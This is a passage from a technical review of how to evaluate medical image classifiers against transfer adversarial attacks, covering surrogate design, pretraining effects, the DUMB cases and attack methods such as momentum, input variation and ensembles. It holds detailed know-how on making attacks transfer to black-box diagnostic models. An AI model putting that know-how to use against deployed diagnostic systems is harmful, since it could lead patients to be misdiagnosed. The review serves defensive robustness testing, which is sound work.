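The vendor may also not know that the weights have leaked, because copying the file leaves the original in place and the product works as before. If the vendor had judged the product safe because transfer attacks rarely succeeded, that judgement would now be wrong.

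A white-box result shows the worst case only if the attack is strong. Some defences distort the model's gradients, so that PGD fails even though adversarial examples still exist close to the original image. Carlini and colleagues recommend using transfer attacks to check for this, with a surrogate as similar to the target as possible. If the transfer attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

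### The case for transfer testing

Most attackers will not have the model's weights. Bortsova and colleagues call attacks without access to the weights the most realistic scenario for medical imaging systems. *CoRPA* (2025), which presents a method for generating adversarial chest X-rays, describes attackers as very unlikely to have access to a diagnostic model's internal information. Fenaux and colleagues make the same point about deployed AI in general. They add that a provider can prevent most query attacks by limiting queries, while a transfer attacker needs to submit the altered image only once.

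These are the researchers' judgements, but the survey by Grosse and colleagues supports them. Outsiders could attack 4.1% of systems if the attack required the model, and 34.6% if it did not. For 7.4% of respondents, outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the outputs, the weights or the training data, which is exactly the transfer attacker's position. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker and call for more transfer studies in which the attacker knows neither the model nor its data.

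White-box results are also a poor guide to which systems need protection first. A hospital with Finlayson's three classifiers would learn from the white-box results only that all of them can be broken. The transfer results differed widely between the tasks, so a hospital with a limited budget could use them to set priorities.

What the attacker is assumed to know can change a study's conclusion about how easy medical models are to attack. Ma and colleagues tested medical models with white-box attacks in 2021 and concluded that these models are easier to attack than models of everyday photographs, because much smaller perturbations were enough. Bortsova and colleagues used transfer attacks and found that the perturbations became visible before the attacks were highly effective. They suggest that medical systems may not be very easy to attack in this setting.

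The two sides disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Carlini and colleagues accept that an evaluation's purpose determines its form. Protecting a spam filter from someone who can't access the model requires a different test from measuring the worst case for a self-driving car. Bortsova and colleagues describe their own advice as a way to get realistic estimates and Carlini's as a way to find the limit of a system's robustness. They also say it may make sense for a company evaluating its own closed system to leave out attackers with complete knowledge.

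Running only transfer attacks is risky because the company cannot tell how much of the model's apparent robustness depends on keeping the weights private. The transfer gap measures this dependence as the amount by which the attack success rate would rise if the weights leaked. Measuring the gap also requires a white-box test, which takes little extra work because the company already has the weights.

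### Private weights and familiar designs

Keeping a model's weights private offers less protection if an attacker can guess the rest of the design. Finlayson and colleagues therefore see a risk in how often developers fine-tune the same few networks pretrained on ImageNet. They also expected most architectures to become public, because diagnostic models need peer review and publication to gain acceptance.

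Grosse's survey suggests that the first point applies well beyond medicine. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models.

The second point looks weaker, at least for commercial products. Half of the 14 products in *A trustworthy AI reality-check* came without even a summary of the method. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found no reported training sample size for more than half of them.

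An attacker may not need the vendor to disclose the architecture, though. If there are only a few likely candidates, the attacker can train a surrogate for each and combine them. The training images are harder to guess, particularly if they came from a hospital's private archive. For a typical commercial product, an evaluator can reasonably start by assuming that the attacker knows or can guess the architecture and the pretraining but does not have the images. This assumption falls between two rungs of the ladder, so the evaluator should list each thing the attacker is assumed to know.

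### Should developers withhold the design?

Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks transfer better between similar models. They therefore advise developers to make a system's model harder to imitate if users might have a motive to manipulate the output and could alter the input without anyone noticing. They say developers of such systems should not publish the model's architecture or how its weights were initialised, and should avoid naming public training datasets or giving detailed information about the patients, scanners and protocols behind the training data.

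Bortsova and colleagues also recommend using fewer standard components. A developer could design a custom architecture, start training from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, and rely less on public images. They present all these measures as a complement to explicit defences, not a replacement, and advise against them where they would significantly reduce the system's performance.

Their results show how much that condition matters. The table gives their models' AUC on unaltered images, with and without ImageNet pretraining. The small training sets were a tenth the size of the larger ones.

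| Task | Larger training set: pretrained / random start | Small training set: pretrained / random start |
|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.61 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.79 / 0.81 |

Giving up pretraining did not reduce accuracy on the pathology task, but on the retinopathy task, with about 3,900 training images, accuracy fell from a useful level to not far above chance. That loss would affect every patient, even if no one attacked the system. A developer with few images should therefore keep the pretraining and find another way to protect the model.

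Withholding details reduces accuracy less, but it does not meet Carlini's conditions for a good secret. An architecture is at least as hard to replace as a set of weights, and an attacker may find it by trying common ones. Secrecy can still delay an attacker, but an evaluator shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of the system, because a single former employee could reveal the details.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Carlini and colleagues consider releasing code and trained models one of the best ways to ensure that an evaluation is correct. They mention an earlier analysis of published defences in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) presents attacks on thirteen published defences, all of which had source code that was either public or available on request.

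In medicine, doctors and patients are among the people who need the information. Bortsova and colleagues want developers to keep publishing how they evaluated a system and on what data, so that others can check that it is safe and works as it should. But a doctor who wants to know whether a model suits a particular group of patients also needs to know who was in the training data, which is among the details Bortsova and colleagues would have developers withhold. Such information is already scarce. Lin and colleagues found that 95.5% of the FDA-cleared devices had no report of demographic representation.

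Private review could reconcile some of these aims. Bortsova and colleagues envisage an outside organisation evaluating a closed system, which could examine the full design without publishing it. This would still exclude independent researchers without a vendor contract. Bortsova and colleagues limit their advice to systems intended for clinical use, and they released the code and models from their own experiments.

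### The measured cost of disclosure

Fenaux and colleagues tried to measure what a developer loses by disclosing a single fact, whether the target model is defended. They treated the attack as a game in which the defender chooses a defended or undefended target, and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate to maximize the target's error rate. The table gives the average error rates on ImageNet photographs for VNI-FGSM, an iterative variant of FGSM designed to transfer well.

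| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In each column, the attacker does better by matching the defender's choice. Suppose the defender announces that choice in advance, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. If the target is undefended, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate, and the error rate is 58.16%. If the target is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. The defender therefore chooses the defended model, which has the lower error rate.

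If neither side knows the other's choice, the defender can do slightly better by choosing at random, using the undefended model 21.53% of the time. The error rate is then 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 = 36.07% if the attacker uses an undefended surrogate, and 0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 36.07% if the attacker uses a defended one. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 percentage points.

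Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. They then let the attacker choose among the nine attacks, which is closer to a real threat. The attacker's gain from disclosure fell to 0.18 points on ImageNet and to zero on CIFAR-10, where the defender did best by always using a defended model. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security even when a developer reveals only this one fact.

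The conflict in their figures is very small. In the ImageNet example, the defender could reveal that it sends 21.53% of images to the undefended model and lose nothing, because at that proportion the attacker gets 36.07% with either surrogate. The defender needs to hide only which model is running at the time of the attack. It could choose the model at random for each image, and Carlini and colleagues explicitly accept such random choices as secrets. Read this way, the experiment is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. The policy would be odd for a hospital, however, because about one image in five would go to the model without a defence.

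The experiment also can't show whether Bortsova's advice is sound. It used no medical images, and it did not measure how much revealing the architecture, the pretraining or the training data would help an attacker. These could matter much more than whether the model is defended. Until someone measures their effect for the system being evaluated, an evaluator who gives a vendor credit for secrecy by assuming a less informed attacker should also test with an attacker who knows the secret.

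## Building a surrogate that matches the attacker

After deciding what the attacker knows, the evaluator chooses an architecture, starting weights and training images for the surrogate, and decides which of them should match the target. Bortsova and colleagues varied all three on medical images. On fundus photographs, with everything else fixed, the surrogate's starting weights determined whether the attack completely reversed the target's ranking or lowered its AUC from 0.94 to 0.80.

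### Two networks and two halves of each dataset

For each of their three tasks (fundus photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node patches), Bortsova and colleagues used two standard networks, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They set aside test images and randomly split the rest into two halves that shared no patients. Each half held about 39,000 fundus photographs, 43,000 X-rays or 147,000 patches. They trained every target on all or part of the first half, and the surrogate on either the same images as the target or images from the second half.

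All the attacks are pure transfer attacks meant to cause any wrong diagnosis. Each AUC in the tables below is an average over both target networks and two attacks, FGSM and a 20-step PGD. The researchers tried six budgets and chose ε = 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1. They ran no white-box attacks, so their results show how the surrogate affects the damage but don't measure the transfer gap.

### Starting weights

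In the first experiment, Bortsova and colleagues trained all models on the same half of the data. They trained each architecture four times, twice from ImageNet weights and twice from random ones, so that they could pair every target with a separately trained surrogate with either initialization. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a surrogate with the same architecture as the target and the second is for one with a different architecture.

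| Target's start | Surrogate's start | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | (no attack) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Random | (no attack) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.69 |

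On fundus photographs, pretraining made attacks transfer far more easily. When the surrogate and target were both pretrained, the target's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00, or to 0.24 if their architectures differed. When both were randomly initialized, it fell from 0.86 to 0.44 or 0.55.

The mismatched pairs show how an evaluator could underestimate transfer attacks. Suppose the product is a pretrained fundus classifier. An evaluator who copies its architecture but trains the surrogate from random weights measures an AUC of 0.80 under attack. Another who guesses the architecture wrong but starts from ImageNet weights measures 0.24. For this task, matching the pretraining matters more than matching the architecture, and any attacker can download the ImageNet weights.

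The same pattern is weaker for chest X-rays. Pretrained pairs fell from 0.78 to 0.31 or 0.50, and randomly initialized pairs fell from 0.75 to 0.48 or 0.64. When the architectures differed and the surrogate was randomly initialized, a pretrained target lost 0.19 and a randomly initialized target lost 0.11. So in that setting, pretraining made the target easier to fool even when the surrogate wasn't pretrained.

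In pathology the effect reversed. Attacks between pretrained models of the same architecture lowered the AUC to 0.61, and attacks between randomly initialized ones lowered it to 0.41. The per-network results in the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues suggest that this average combines two different effects. With Inception as both target and surrogate, the AUC depended on whether the target was pretrained. Pretrained targets kept an AUC of 0.67 to 0.72 and randomly initialized ones 0.44 to 0.50, whichever surrogate was used. With DenseNet, the AUC depended most on whether the target and surrogate were initialized the same way, ending between 0.34 and 0.54 for matched pairs and between 0.69 and 0.76 for mismatched pairs.

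Bortsova and colleagues noticed that attacks transferred best between pretrained models where pretraining had improved accuracy most. Pretraining raised the AUC on unaltered images by 0.08 for fundus photographs and 0.03 for chest X-rays, but did not raise it for pathology. They suggest that pretrained copies of one network may end up with similar features because they start from identical weights. They also suggest that pretrained models may keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, and keep more of it when it is more useful for the medical task. Identical weights can't be the only cause, because pretraining also improved transfer between different architectures, which can't share starting weights.

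The explanation is plausible but rests on three tasks, and the researchers didn't measure how close the models' decision boundaries were. An evaluator can still use it as a low-effort early warning. If the target's network does much worse when trained from random weights, the product probably relies heavily on its public pretraining, and attacks built on other models with the same pretraining deserve the most attention.

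### Training images

The second experiment changed the surrogate's images. All models started from random weights, and every target trained on the first half of the data.

| Surrogate's training images | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The target's own | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| The other half | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
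| A half-sized part of the other half | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.71 |

With the same architecture, a surrogate trained on the other half did less damage on all three tasks, even though it had about as many images from the same source. Pathology changed the most, from 0.41 to 0.67. When the architectures differed, the choice of training images made little difference for chest X-rays or pathology.

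An evaluator therefore can't test each kind of ignorance separately and add up the results. In pathology, training the surrogate on the wrong images raised the target's AUC under attack by 0.26, and using the wrong architecture raised it by 0.30. Adding both increases to the starting AUC of 0.41 predicts 0.97 for an attacker who has neither the right images nor the right architecture, which is higher than the target's AUC with no attack. The measured AUC was 0.74. If the threat model includes an attacker who lacks both, the evaluator has to build a surrogate with both mismatches.

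On fundus photographs, the size of the surrogate's training set mattered more than which half of the data it came from. Switching the surrogate to the other half raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.56, and then halving its training set to about 19,500 photographs raised the AUC to 0.75.

The main text of Bortsova and colleagues' paper reports that changing the training images weakened same-architecture attacks for both networks and both attack methods. Their supplement shows no such weakening for DenseNet on fundus photographs. A DenseNet surrogate trained on the target's own images lowered a DenseNet target's AUC to 0.45 with FGSM and 0.53 with PGD, and one trained on the other half of the data lowered it to 0.45 and 0.51. The average weakening comes entirely from Inception, where the AUC under attack rose from 0.29 to 0.54 with FGSM and from 0.51 to 0.74 with PGD. Keeping the DenseNet's training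 images private would have given no protection against an attacker with as many similar photographs.

In pathology, halving the surrogate's training set didn't weaken the attack. Part of this result looks doubtful, because the supplement gives identical figures for the Inception surrogates trained on the full and the halved set, for both targets and both attacks. The researchers may have entered one surrogate's results twice. Attacks made with the DenseNet surrogates became slightly more damaging with less data. The halved set still had 73,728 patches, which may have been plenty for this task.

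### A small private archive against a large public one

A vendor with few images would probably keep the pretraining, and the third experiment by Bortsova and colleagues is closer to that situation. They trained the targets on a tenth of the first half of the data (about 3,900 fundus photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 14,900 patches) and the surrogates on the entire second half. This simulates a company that has fine-tuned a public network on its private archive, and an attacker who has a much larger collection of similar images but none of the company's.

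| Target and surrogate | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Both pretrained, different architecture | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random-start target, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Both random, same architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Both random, different architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

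In the more realistic setting, the attack kept about 80% of its effect on fundus photographs but less than a quarter on chest X-rays and pathology. When pretrained models shared both architecture and images, the attack had lowered AUC by 0.94 on fundus photographs, 0.47 on X-rays and 0.26 on pathology. Here, with the same architecture, the losses were 0.75, 0.11 and 0.06.

Pretraining probably explains much of this. For the fundus classifier, trained on 3,900 photographs, it raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.88, so about 70% of the model's advantage over chance depended on weights that anyone can download. An attacker who starts from those weights already has much of the target model without seeing any private images. Pretraining raised the AUC by only 0.05 on chest X-rays and slightly reduced it in pathology. Those targets depended more on their own training images, which the attacker didn't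 have.

The pathology figures don't fit this account perfectly. The attack hurt pretrained targets slightly more than randomly initialized ones, even though pretraining hadn't improved their accuracy. The difference is only a few hundredths, but it is a reason to test a product directly before relying on the pattern.

Random-start targets were barely affected by any attack. On fundus photographs this isn't reassuring, because the classifier performed poorly even on unaltered images. The pathology target is more informative, because its AUC on unaltered patches was 0.81 and attacks from a surrogate with the same architecture lowered it by only 0.03. When the same design was trained on ten times as many patches, attacks from a surrogate trained on the other half had lowered its AUC by 0.20. A model trained on a small set may learn enough peculiarities of that set that attacks from a surrogate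 don't transfer well, but those peculiarities don't protect it from an attacker who has the weights.

For a typical commercial product, an evaluator could use the two pretrained rows as a template. The row with the same architecture represents an attacker who guessed the network correctly, and the other row represents one who guessed wrong.

According to the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues, the fundus figure of 0.45 averages two very different cases. Attacks from a DenseNet surrogate lowered the Inception target's AUC to 0.37 with FGSM and 0.22 with PGD, while attacks in the opposite direction lowered the DenseNet target's AUC only to 0.59 and 0.60. When the targets had trained on the full first half, the DenseNet was easier to fool this way. Its AUC fell to 0.20 with FGSM and 0.16 with PGD, compared with 0.32 and 0.28 for the Inception target. Neither network was consistently the better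 surrogate, so an evaluator should train both.

Averaging over attacks also makes the threat look milder. For fundus models of the same architecture, the average of 0.13 includes PGD results of 0.08 and 0.01. A report should give the result for every combination of surrogate and attack and mark the worst one. The worst result somewhat overstates the threat from a pure transfer attacker, who can't see which combination works best on the target.

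### Two halves of a dataset and two hospitals

Splitting one dataset gives the surrogate different patients, but both halves still come from the same mix of cameras or scanners and the same labelling procedure. Bortsova and colleagues also cropped and resized every fundus photograph identically, and trained both models with the same loss function and the same random flips and rotations. They list preprocessing, augmentation and the loss among the similarities that future tests should vary.

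A real outsider would have to guess all of these. The figures for a small private archive may therefore overstate, by an unknown amount, what an attacker with images from another hospital can do. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* doesn't resolve this, because it tested surrogates only against models of the same family and, judging by the number of configurations, only against models trained on the same dataset.

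An evaluator with images from two hospitals can run the missing test by leaving the target unchanged and training the surrogate only on images from the hospital that contributed no data to the target. Whoever trains the surrogate should choose the preprocessing without looking at the vendor's code. Comparing this surrogate with one trained on held-out images from the target's own hospital would separate the effect of new patients from the effect of a new institution.

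The results are also limited to Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, convolutional networks from 2016 and 2017. They don't cover vision transformers, either as the target or as the surrogate.

Chance also affects how well a surrogate's attacks transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes an experiment with 102 copies of one network, VGG-19, all trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Two served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. The two surrogates had similar training, but their attacks transferred noticeably differently. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 in the tables above could therefore come from randomness in training. Anyone building a surrogate should train several copies with different random seeds and report the spread.

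### The DUMB cases

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) were trying to test models that large IT companies offer online when they realised they didn't know what data, class balance or architecture to give their surrogate. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they built a framework around these three unknowns, called DUMB for dataset sources, model architecture and balance.

| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance |
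|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

To test the cases, Alecci and colleagues collected two sets of everyday photographs, one from Bing and one from Google. Each classifier had to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, the researchers trained 24 models, one for every combination of two image sources, three architectures and four class ratios. They then used each model to generate attacks on all 24, with seven attack methods.

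Architecture mattered most. Attacks worked better in the four cases where the surrogate and target had the same architecture, including C5 and C6, where the images came from different search engines. They mostly failed in the other cases, where simple edits such as blurring the image or pasting a black square on it more often did better than the gradient attacks. This suggests that medical evaluations could usefully test simple edits too, because the surrogate adds little if a simple edit fools the target as often as the attack does.

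The evidence on data sources is weaker than the framework's name suggests. Alecci and colleagues tested this factor by comparing attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with the reverse. The surrogate and target have different training data in both cases, so the comparison shows whether the direction matters, but not how much an attacker loses by having the wrong data. The split halves of the medical datasets are better evidence of that loss, even though they come from a single source.

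Class balance is the framework's most useful addition for medicine. When one class made up only 20% of the target's training images, attackers could easily get its images classified as the common class, whatever surrogate they used, but the reverse was very hard. In medical datasets the rare class is often the disease. If the pattern holds there, transfer attacks would be easier for an insurer who wants to hide disease than for a clinic that wants to fake it. Bortsova and colleagues couldn't have seen this, because their random halves contain about the same mix of cases and an AUC combines both kinds of error. An evaluator can check for it by giving the surrogate a different share of diseased images and reporting missed disease and false alarms separately.

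These findings don't apply directly to medicine. The tasks were easy and had only two classes, and the attacks could be very visible. Alecci and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 30 times the limit in the medical experiments.

Two changes would make the cases fit a medical evaluation better. The first is to add pretraining as a fourth condition. All the DUMB models were fine-tuned networks, so the framework doesn't account for pretraining, the factor that mattered most on fundus photographs. The second is to split C1 by whether the surrogate has the same weights as the target. Alecci and colleagues treat C1 as a white-box attack, but a surrogate can match the target's data, architecture and balance and still have different weights. The surrogate in the Finlayson experiment very probably did.

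How much a case number tells a reader also depends on the experiment behind it. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied the cases to models that detect faked faces. Its PGD attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time in C1, 89.8% in C3, 65.1% in C5 and 66.7% in C7. All the detectors, including the surrogates, were trained on one dataset, and only the attacked images in C5 and C7 came from another. Those two figures therefore aren't evidence about an attacker with different training data. By the paper's formula, the C5 figure even comes from attacking detectors with their own gradients. A reader who sees a "cross-dataset" result should check whether the surrogate's training data changed or only the test images.

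### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

If the target has a defence, the surrogate may need one too. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training images. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended the DUMB tests to adversarially trained targets and ran about 130,000 evaluations. However, all its gradient attacks came from ordinary surrogates, so the tests don't cover an attacker who responds by training a defended one.

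Fenaux and colleagues found that an attacker with a defended surrogate does better against defended targets, and that how robust the surrogate was hardly mattered. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found the same advantage on ImageNet photographs with a newer attack designed to transfer. Defended targets classified 48.1% of the altered images correctly when the attack came from ordinary surrogates, and 13.2% when it came from defended ones.

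The two studies disagree about which surrogates work better against ordinary targets. Fenaux and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates raised the ImageNet error rate by 33.2 points, compared with 5.4 to 8.2 for defended ones. Awad and colleagues found defended surrogates more effective, leaving ordinary targets with 26.6% accuracy, compared with 32.9% for ordinary surrogates. They suggest that adversarial training makes a model rely on an object's shape more than on fine texture. Other models also use shape, so an attack that disrupts it would work on many of them.

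The size of the allowed pixel change may account for much of the disagreement. On ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues allowed changes of 4 grey levels out of 255, and Awad and colleagues allowed 16. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD at both limits in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. At 16 grey levels, attacks from a defended vision transformer fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. At 4 grey levels, attacks from a defended ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 5.6% of the time, and attacks from the ordinary model fooled the defended one 0.4% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a large change can spoil the image itself, which would lower any model's accuracy even if the two models shared no weakness.

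Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, because the surrogate changed too. The studies also used different defended models. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of only 2 grey levels, so these models may have kept more in common with ordinary models than a strongly defended surrogate would. Running the same surrogates against the same ordinary targets at both budgets would show which difference matters.

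None of these three studies tested medical images. The medical experiments used a budget of about two and a half grey levels, which is much closer to 4 than to 16, so ordinary surrogates are the sensible default for an undefended medical classifier. If the vendor has used adversarial training, or won't say, the evaluator should attack with both kinds of surrogate and report the results separately.

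## Choosing the attack method and the perturbation size

In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, iterative FGSM used a ResNet-50 as its surrogate and fooled it on 99.6% of images, but fooled ViT, a vision transformer, on only 7.5%. A newer attack called OPS fooled ViT on 90.6% with the same surrogate, images and perturbation budget. An evaluator who tried only iterative FGSM would have thought ViT was robust.

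The iterative attack had overfitted the surrogate, so its high success rate on that model shows that the attack code works, but not that the attack will transfer. The definition of the transfer gap fixes the target, images and perturbation budget but not the attack method, so an evaluator should use the strongest available attack for each measurement. PGD is a reasonable choice for the white-box measurement but often a poor one for the transfer measurement.

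### Momentum, input variation and ensembles

Attackers have three common ways to keep a perturbation from depending too much on one surrogate. Momentum adds up the gradients from successive steps:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attack then moves each pixel by the sign of g instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The factor μ sets how much of the previous running total to keep. Suppose μ is 1 and one pixel's scaled gradient over three steps is 3, 3 and −1. PGD brightens the pixel twice and then darkens it. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 6 and 5, so the attack brightens it all three times. Momentum therefore keeps a brief reversal, which may be a quirk of the surrogate, from changing the direction of the attack.

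Input variation changes the image at random before each gradient calculation. The diverse inputs method (DI, or DIM) resizes the image and pads it back to its original size. Other methods shift it, rescale its brightness or shuffle blocks of it, and many average the gradients over several altered copies. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the random flips and crops used in training to help a model generalise to new images. In an attack, the perturbation has to generalise from the surrogate to new models.

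The surrogate must still be able to recognise the original class in the transformed image. Zhao and colleagues found that Admix, which blends in a picture from another class, lowered the surrogate's score for the original class before any attack began. Shuffling blocks of an image may leave a cat recognisable but could destroy the anatomy that a chest X-ray classifier relies on. An evaluator can check whether the class is still recognisable by measuring the surrogate's AUC on transformed images without adversarial perturbations.

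An ensemble attack increases the loss of several surrogates at once, so a direction that works against only one of them gets less weight. In the benchmark, replacing the single ResNet-50 with four convolutional networks raised the momentum attack's success on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

The table gives the benchmark's success rates in percent, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. The middle columns are averages over three other convolutional networks and over four transformers, including ViT.

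| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Other convolutional networks | Transformers | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| With momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 14.5 |
| With momentum and resizing (DIM) | 98.7 | 64.8 | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 93.6 | 81.6 | 68.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.8 | 90.6 |

MEF searches for a perturbation whose neighbours also fool the surrogate, and OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations. The success rates of the four iterative attacks other than OPS differ by barely a percentage point on the surrogate, and OPS does no better there. Yet their success rates on transformers range from 12% to 95%.

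The momentum attack lost 27 points between convolutional networks and transformers, while OPS lost 4. Much of the apparent protection from a different type of architecture therefore came from using a weak attack. The drop also depends on which architecture is the surrogate. TGR, an attack designed for transformers, used ViT as the surrogate and averaged 69% both on four convolutional networks and on three other transformers. An evaluator who doesn't know the target's architecture has a good reason to include a transformer among the surrogates.

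Some of the benchmark's figures include white-box results and can be mistaken for transfer rates. The overall average for each attack includes the surrogate, so the iterative FGSM averages 27.7% over all 13 models but 21.7% without the surrogate. In the ensemble experiments, the four convolutional networks are both surrogates and targets, so their rates of nearly 100% are white-box results, and only the other columns show transfer.

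The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. The L2T attack fooled ViT on 41.5% of images when it had to produce one particular wrong label, and on 63.2% when any wrong label counted. Another attack that had to produce a particular label succeeded on every image on the surrogate but on 0.9% on ViT. The two goals are the same for a classifier with two labels, since only one label is wrong, but they differ for a skin classifier with seven diagnoses if the attacker needs it to output melanoma.

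These rates come from attacks on photographs with perturbations of up to 16 grey levels out of 255, over six times the limit in the medical experiments of Bortsova and colleagues. They are useful for choosing attacks to try, but not for predicting how often an attack will fool a medical model.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

A newer attack isn't necessarily stronger. Wang and colleagues found that several recent methods transferred worse than an older one, VMI-FGSM, and attributed the confusion about which attacks are stronger to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Zhao and colleagues examined the problem by testing 23 attacks on 5,000 photographs that all four of their convolutional networks classified correctly.

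In one comparison, the number of random copies decided which of two attacks won. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, the VT attack succeeded on 68.6% of images with 20 copies, while DI succeeded on 65.4% with one. When DI also used 20 copies, it reached 76.5%. When all five input-variation attacks used the same number of copies, DI, the oldest, did best and Admix, the newest, did poorly.

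The results of the 2026 benchmark fit the explanation that Admix's advantage came from extra gradient calculations. Admix averaged 56.6% and DIM 49.6%, but DEM, which is similar to DIM except that it averages over several resized copies, reached an average of 68.1%. The extra calculations also take computing time, which Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report.

The number of steps needs the same care. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, momentum attacks peaked within 10 steps, and further steps sometimes reduced transfer. Other iterative attacks needed more steps, so the researchers ran them for 50. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps, which shows whether an attack stopped too early or ran long enough to overfit. Their earlier paper, *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022), also recommended stopping momentum attacks early.

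An evaluator simulating a pure transfer attacker can't use the target to choose the best point on that curve, but can use a third model. The evaluator computes the attack on the surrogate, chooses the method and number of steps that work best on the third model, and then tests that choice once on the target. Separately reporting the best result over all settings is still useful because it warns readers what a luckier attacker could do.

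Two careful studies can report very different success rates for a basic attack. Zhao and Wang both used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same perturbation budget. Plain PGD fooled VGG-19 on 72.7% of images in Zhao's experiment, while iterative FGSM fooled the closely related VGG-16 on 36.5% in Wang's. The two experiments used different images and numbers of steps, and may have used different versions of the pretrained weights. Wang and colleagues warn that the newer public ResNet weights are more robust, so a report should name the exact version.

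Trying several kinds of attack also matters when a model has a defence, because a defence may work against some kinds and not others. Zhao and colleagues tested NRP, a purification network designed to remove perturbations from an image before it reaches the classifier. One attack fooled the defended system on 2.0% of images and another on 93.3%. NRP had been trained on smooth, large-scale perturbations and removed those well, but it handled fine-grained ones badly. By contrast, DiffPure, which cleans images by adding random noise and then removing it, handled smooth, large-scale perturbations badly.

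They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, without knowing its architecture or training data. PGD changed its top label on 55% of images, and the best attack did so on 94%. They tested each attack on only 100 images and counted any change of label, so some of the changes may also occur with ordinary noise.

### Visibility under the same limit

The perturbation budget limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels change by that full amount. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks with identical budgets on five measures of visibility and found that nearly all transfer attacks were more visible than PGD. One measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, falls as the average squared change grows. It was 28.1 decibels for PGD and 24.9 for the momentum attack, so the momentum attack's average squared change was roughly twice as large.

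DI scored 28.0, almost the same as PGD, and raised success on a DenseNet target from 79.6% to 99.0%. Momentum raised it only to 85.7%. So some attacks transfer better partly because they change the image more, while others use the same amount of change more effectively. A table that gives only ε does not show this difference.

The two attacks in the medical experiments also change images by different amounts at the same ε. FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full ε, while PGD often changes pixels by less. Bortsova and colleagues compared original and altered images using the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns. At the same ε, FGSM images were less similar to the originals than PGD images were in all three imaging types.

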